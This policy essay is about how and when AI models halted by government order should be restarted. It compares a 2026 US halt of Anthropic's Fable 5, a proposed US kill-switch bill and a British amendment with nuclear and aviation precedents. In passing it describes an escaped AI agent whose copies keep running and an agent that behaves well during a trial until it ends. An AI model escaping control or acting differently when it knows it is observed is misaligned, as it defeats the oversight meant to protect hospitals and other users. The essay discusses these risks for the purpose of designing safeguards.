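Some of these promises could make the next emergency easier to handle. But several concern models that did not yet exist, and they have little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described Lutnick's conditions as "the price of getting back online". An official who can keep one product switched off until its maker cooperates on others has bargaining power that Congress never expressly granted. A law could limit this power by allowing only conditions that address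 the danger that prompted the halt and giving the restart decision to someone who did not order it.

### Who has to prove what

Who bears the burden of proof can determine whether a halted system restarts. In November 2024, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because its operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. Nobody had proved that the fault was active, so the same evidence would have favoured a restart if the regulator had borne the burden.

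In June the burden of proof fell on Anthropic in practice, because its models stayed off while the two sides disagreed. Officials can reasonably require a developer to show that it has fixed a particular flaw, but the developer cannot prove that no flaws remain. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If officials required full resistance before every restart, a temporary halt would become permanent.

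A workable test would specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easy the technique is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if, as Anthropic found, weaker models could do the same things. Developers have an interest in a lenient scale, so an independent body should set the passing score. The criteria would also need adapting for an escaped agent, where the main concern would be whether copies were still running.

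The burden of proof can be divided between the government and the developer. The government should have to show that a specific danger remains, since otherwise it could keep a service closed on suspicion alone. The developer should have to hand over logs and test results, and if it withholds them, officials should be free to assume that they are unfavourable.

### No end date in the AI Kill Switch Act

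The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, sets no end date for a shutdown order and no conditions for a restart. The company would have to preserve the model's weights so it could run the model again later, but the bill does not name anyone to approve the restart. Presumably the Homeland Security secretary, who would give the shutdown order, could withdraw it.

The bill's two appeals would be of little use to a company that had repaired its model. The 48-hour deadline for petitioning the secretary might pass before the company knew what had gone wrong. A company that finished its repair on day 25 could still go to the appeals court until day 60, but the judges would normally examine whether the order was lawful when the secretary gave it, and might not consider the repair. The bill provides no procedure for a company that finishes its repair after day 60.

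The bill also counts an unanswered petition as refused. This default is sensible in the first week, because an overworked secretary should not release a dangerous model by missing a deadline, but it is hard to defend in the sixth month. Congress could keep it for perhaps 14 days and then require the secretary to justify each extension. Congress could also let the company apply again whenever it has new evidence.

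### Conditions for resuming in the British amendment

*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) is a proposed kill-switch amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them during a catastrophic emergency. Before a data centre could resume operating, its operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent a recurrence. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons for the shutdown within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

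MPs took up the amendment on 16 June, four days after the order against Anthropic (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a version that applies the same conditions to companies that deploy AI on a large scale (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). That is an improvement, because the company that knows how to fix a model may not own the building where it runs.

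Neither version states who would judge whether the measures were good enough, and neither sets an end date. The minister could fill these gaps in later regulations.

The High Court could change or cancel requirements and order compensation. Read literally, however, the text would let an operator seek these remedies only when the minister used enforcement powers, for example by closing the premises of an operator suspected of disobeying. An operator that obeyed the first order immediately would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, which is a weaker remedy. Parliament should give operators that comply a remedy at least as strong as the one available to those that don't.

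The UK government rejected the kill switch, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). In October it proposed its own amendment, which is meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment resembles Sobel's conditions for resuming, but it does not include the power to halt systems in the first place.

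### Reactors that nobody ordered to close

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, all of Japan's nuclear reactors were shut down by May 2012 without a general shutdown order. Japanese reactors have to close regularly for inspection, and as each one did, the government and local leaders withheld their agreement to restart it.

Restarting a nuclear reactor in Japan now requires approval from the Nuclear Regulation Authority, created in 2012. In practice, it also requires the consent of the prefecture's governor and the host town. No statute gives them a veto, but electricity companies have safety agreements with them and don't restart reactors over their objections.

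The regulator's safety approval and the governor's consent can come years apart. Japan's nuclear regulator found two reactors at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant safe in December 2017, but later barred the plant's operator from running it for more than two years because of security failures. The governor of Niigata agreed to a restart only in November 2025, and the first of the two reactors started up in January 2026.

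Local consent gives the people an accident would harm most a say in the restart. An AI system usually has no equivalent local population, since an agent running in Virginia can damage a hospital in Kenya. Hospitals and utilities that depend on the halted model, or that it has attacked, would be the closest substitute. They should be able to give evidence about a restart but not veto it, because one hospital's fears could then keep the system off for everyone.

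### An aircraft with several restart dates

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed two days later. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the flight-control software and the agency required new pilot training. Canada and the European Union cleared it in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in January 2023.

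Before the crashes, foreign regulators had often relied on the FAA's judgement. But the FAA had approved the original design and left much of the checking to Boeing employees, so European officials carried out their own review afterwards. The Europeans also let pilots silence a false stall warning that could distract them in an emergency. Letting each regulator decide separately delayed the aircraft's return in some countries, but it gave passengers a check on an agency that had made a serious mistake.

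Separate restart dates for each country would work for an AI service if its developer could reliably keep it out of countries that had not approved it. They would give much less protection against an agent that attacks other computers. A country can keep a grounded aircraft out of its airspace, but an agent that one government has allowed to restart could reach hospital computers in countries where it is still banned. Those countries' governments should at least see the test results before the restart.

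### Ackerman's growing majorities

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of lapse clause in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could use emergency powers alone for about a week. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for two months. Extending them for another two months would take a 60 per cent vote, the two months after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator".

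If 65 of 100 legislators supported an AI halt throughout, it would survive the first two votes and fail the third, after a little more than four months. In that third vote, 31 opponents would be enough to end it.

Ackerman was writing about the detention of suspects after terrorist attacks. He feared that a frightened majority would keep giving the government exceptional powers long afterward, so he wanted each extension to be harder to approve than the last. The rule also suits a general halt of many AI services, because a government could use such a halt to control the economy or silence critics.

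Ackerman's rule is a poor fit for a particular system that remains dangerous. Public fear usually fades after an attack, but a model that can disable power grids will be just as capable six months later if nobody has repaired it. To get the model restarted, its developer would need to win over only a minority of legislators. The majority required to keep it halted also grows as people forget the accident, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause.

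Ackerman's supporters could reply that ordinary law, not emergency powers, should deal with a lasting danger. Legislators could use the first few months to pass a statute restricting the dangerous system, and a normal majority could keep that statute in force. This is a good answer if they can agree in time, but a political deadlock would let the system restart.

A strict limit on extending emergency powers can also fail if the government can use a different law. South Africa's constitution requires 60 per cent of the National Assembly to approve repeated extensions of a state of emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister extend the measures month by month, and it did so for about two years. An American government facing a strict limit on AI shutdowns could similarly turn to export controls.

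If a halt covers a single model, it would be better for each renewal to require stronger evidence than to require more votes. An official might extend the halt once based on preliminary tests, but any further extension would need independent confirmation that the danger remained. A halt covering much of the economy should also need the legislature's approval, with a larger majority for each renewal.

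### Restarting for some users first

A partial restart can restore the most valuable uses of a system while investigators continue their work. The medicine-ordering agent could at first draft orders for a pharmacist to approve, and later be allowed to send them itself. Officials could also start with a few hospitals, although a small trial may miss a rare fault. If the fault appeared on average once in every 100 hospital-weeks, a one-week trial in ten hospitals would have only a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, while a three-week trial in a hundred hospitals would have a 95 per cent chance. An agent that could recognise a trial might also behave well until the trial ended.

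Whoever decides which users regain access first gives those users an advantage. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American, and that the original ban had also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, objected to "the government picking the customers". Officials could answer him by publishing the criteria for early access. These might put hospitals and network defenders first, wherever they are based, because of the harm they prevent.

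The pressure to restart grows with users' losses. When Fable 5 became unavailable, developers' automated work stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle with the government. In a society-wide halt, the pressure would be much greater because customers might have no rival model to switch to.

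Regulators can resist pressure to restart early. In December 2019 the head of the FAA told Boeing that its timetable for returning the 737 MAX to service was unrealistic, and the aircraft stayed grounded for another 11 months. But the decision should also take account of what users lose while a system is halted. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan's reactors closed led people to use less heating, and that more people died as a result than from the Fukushima nuclear accident itself.

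Officials deciding on a restart need regular reports from hospitals and other essential users about the harm the halt is causing. Developers and investors will report their losses without being asked, but a patient whose treatment was late because a pharmacist had to order by telephone may never learn that the halt caused the delay.
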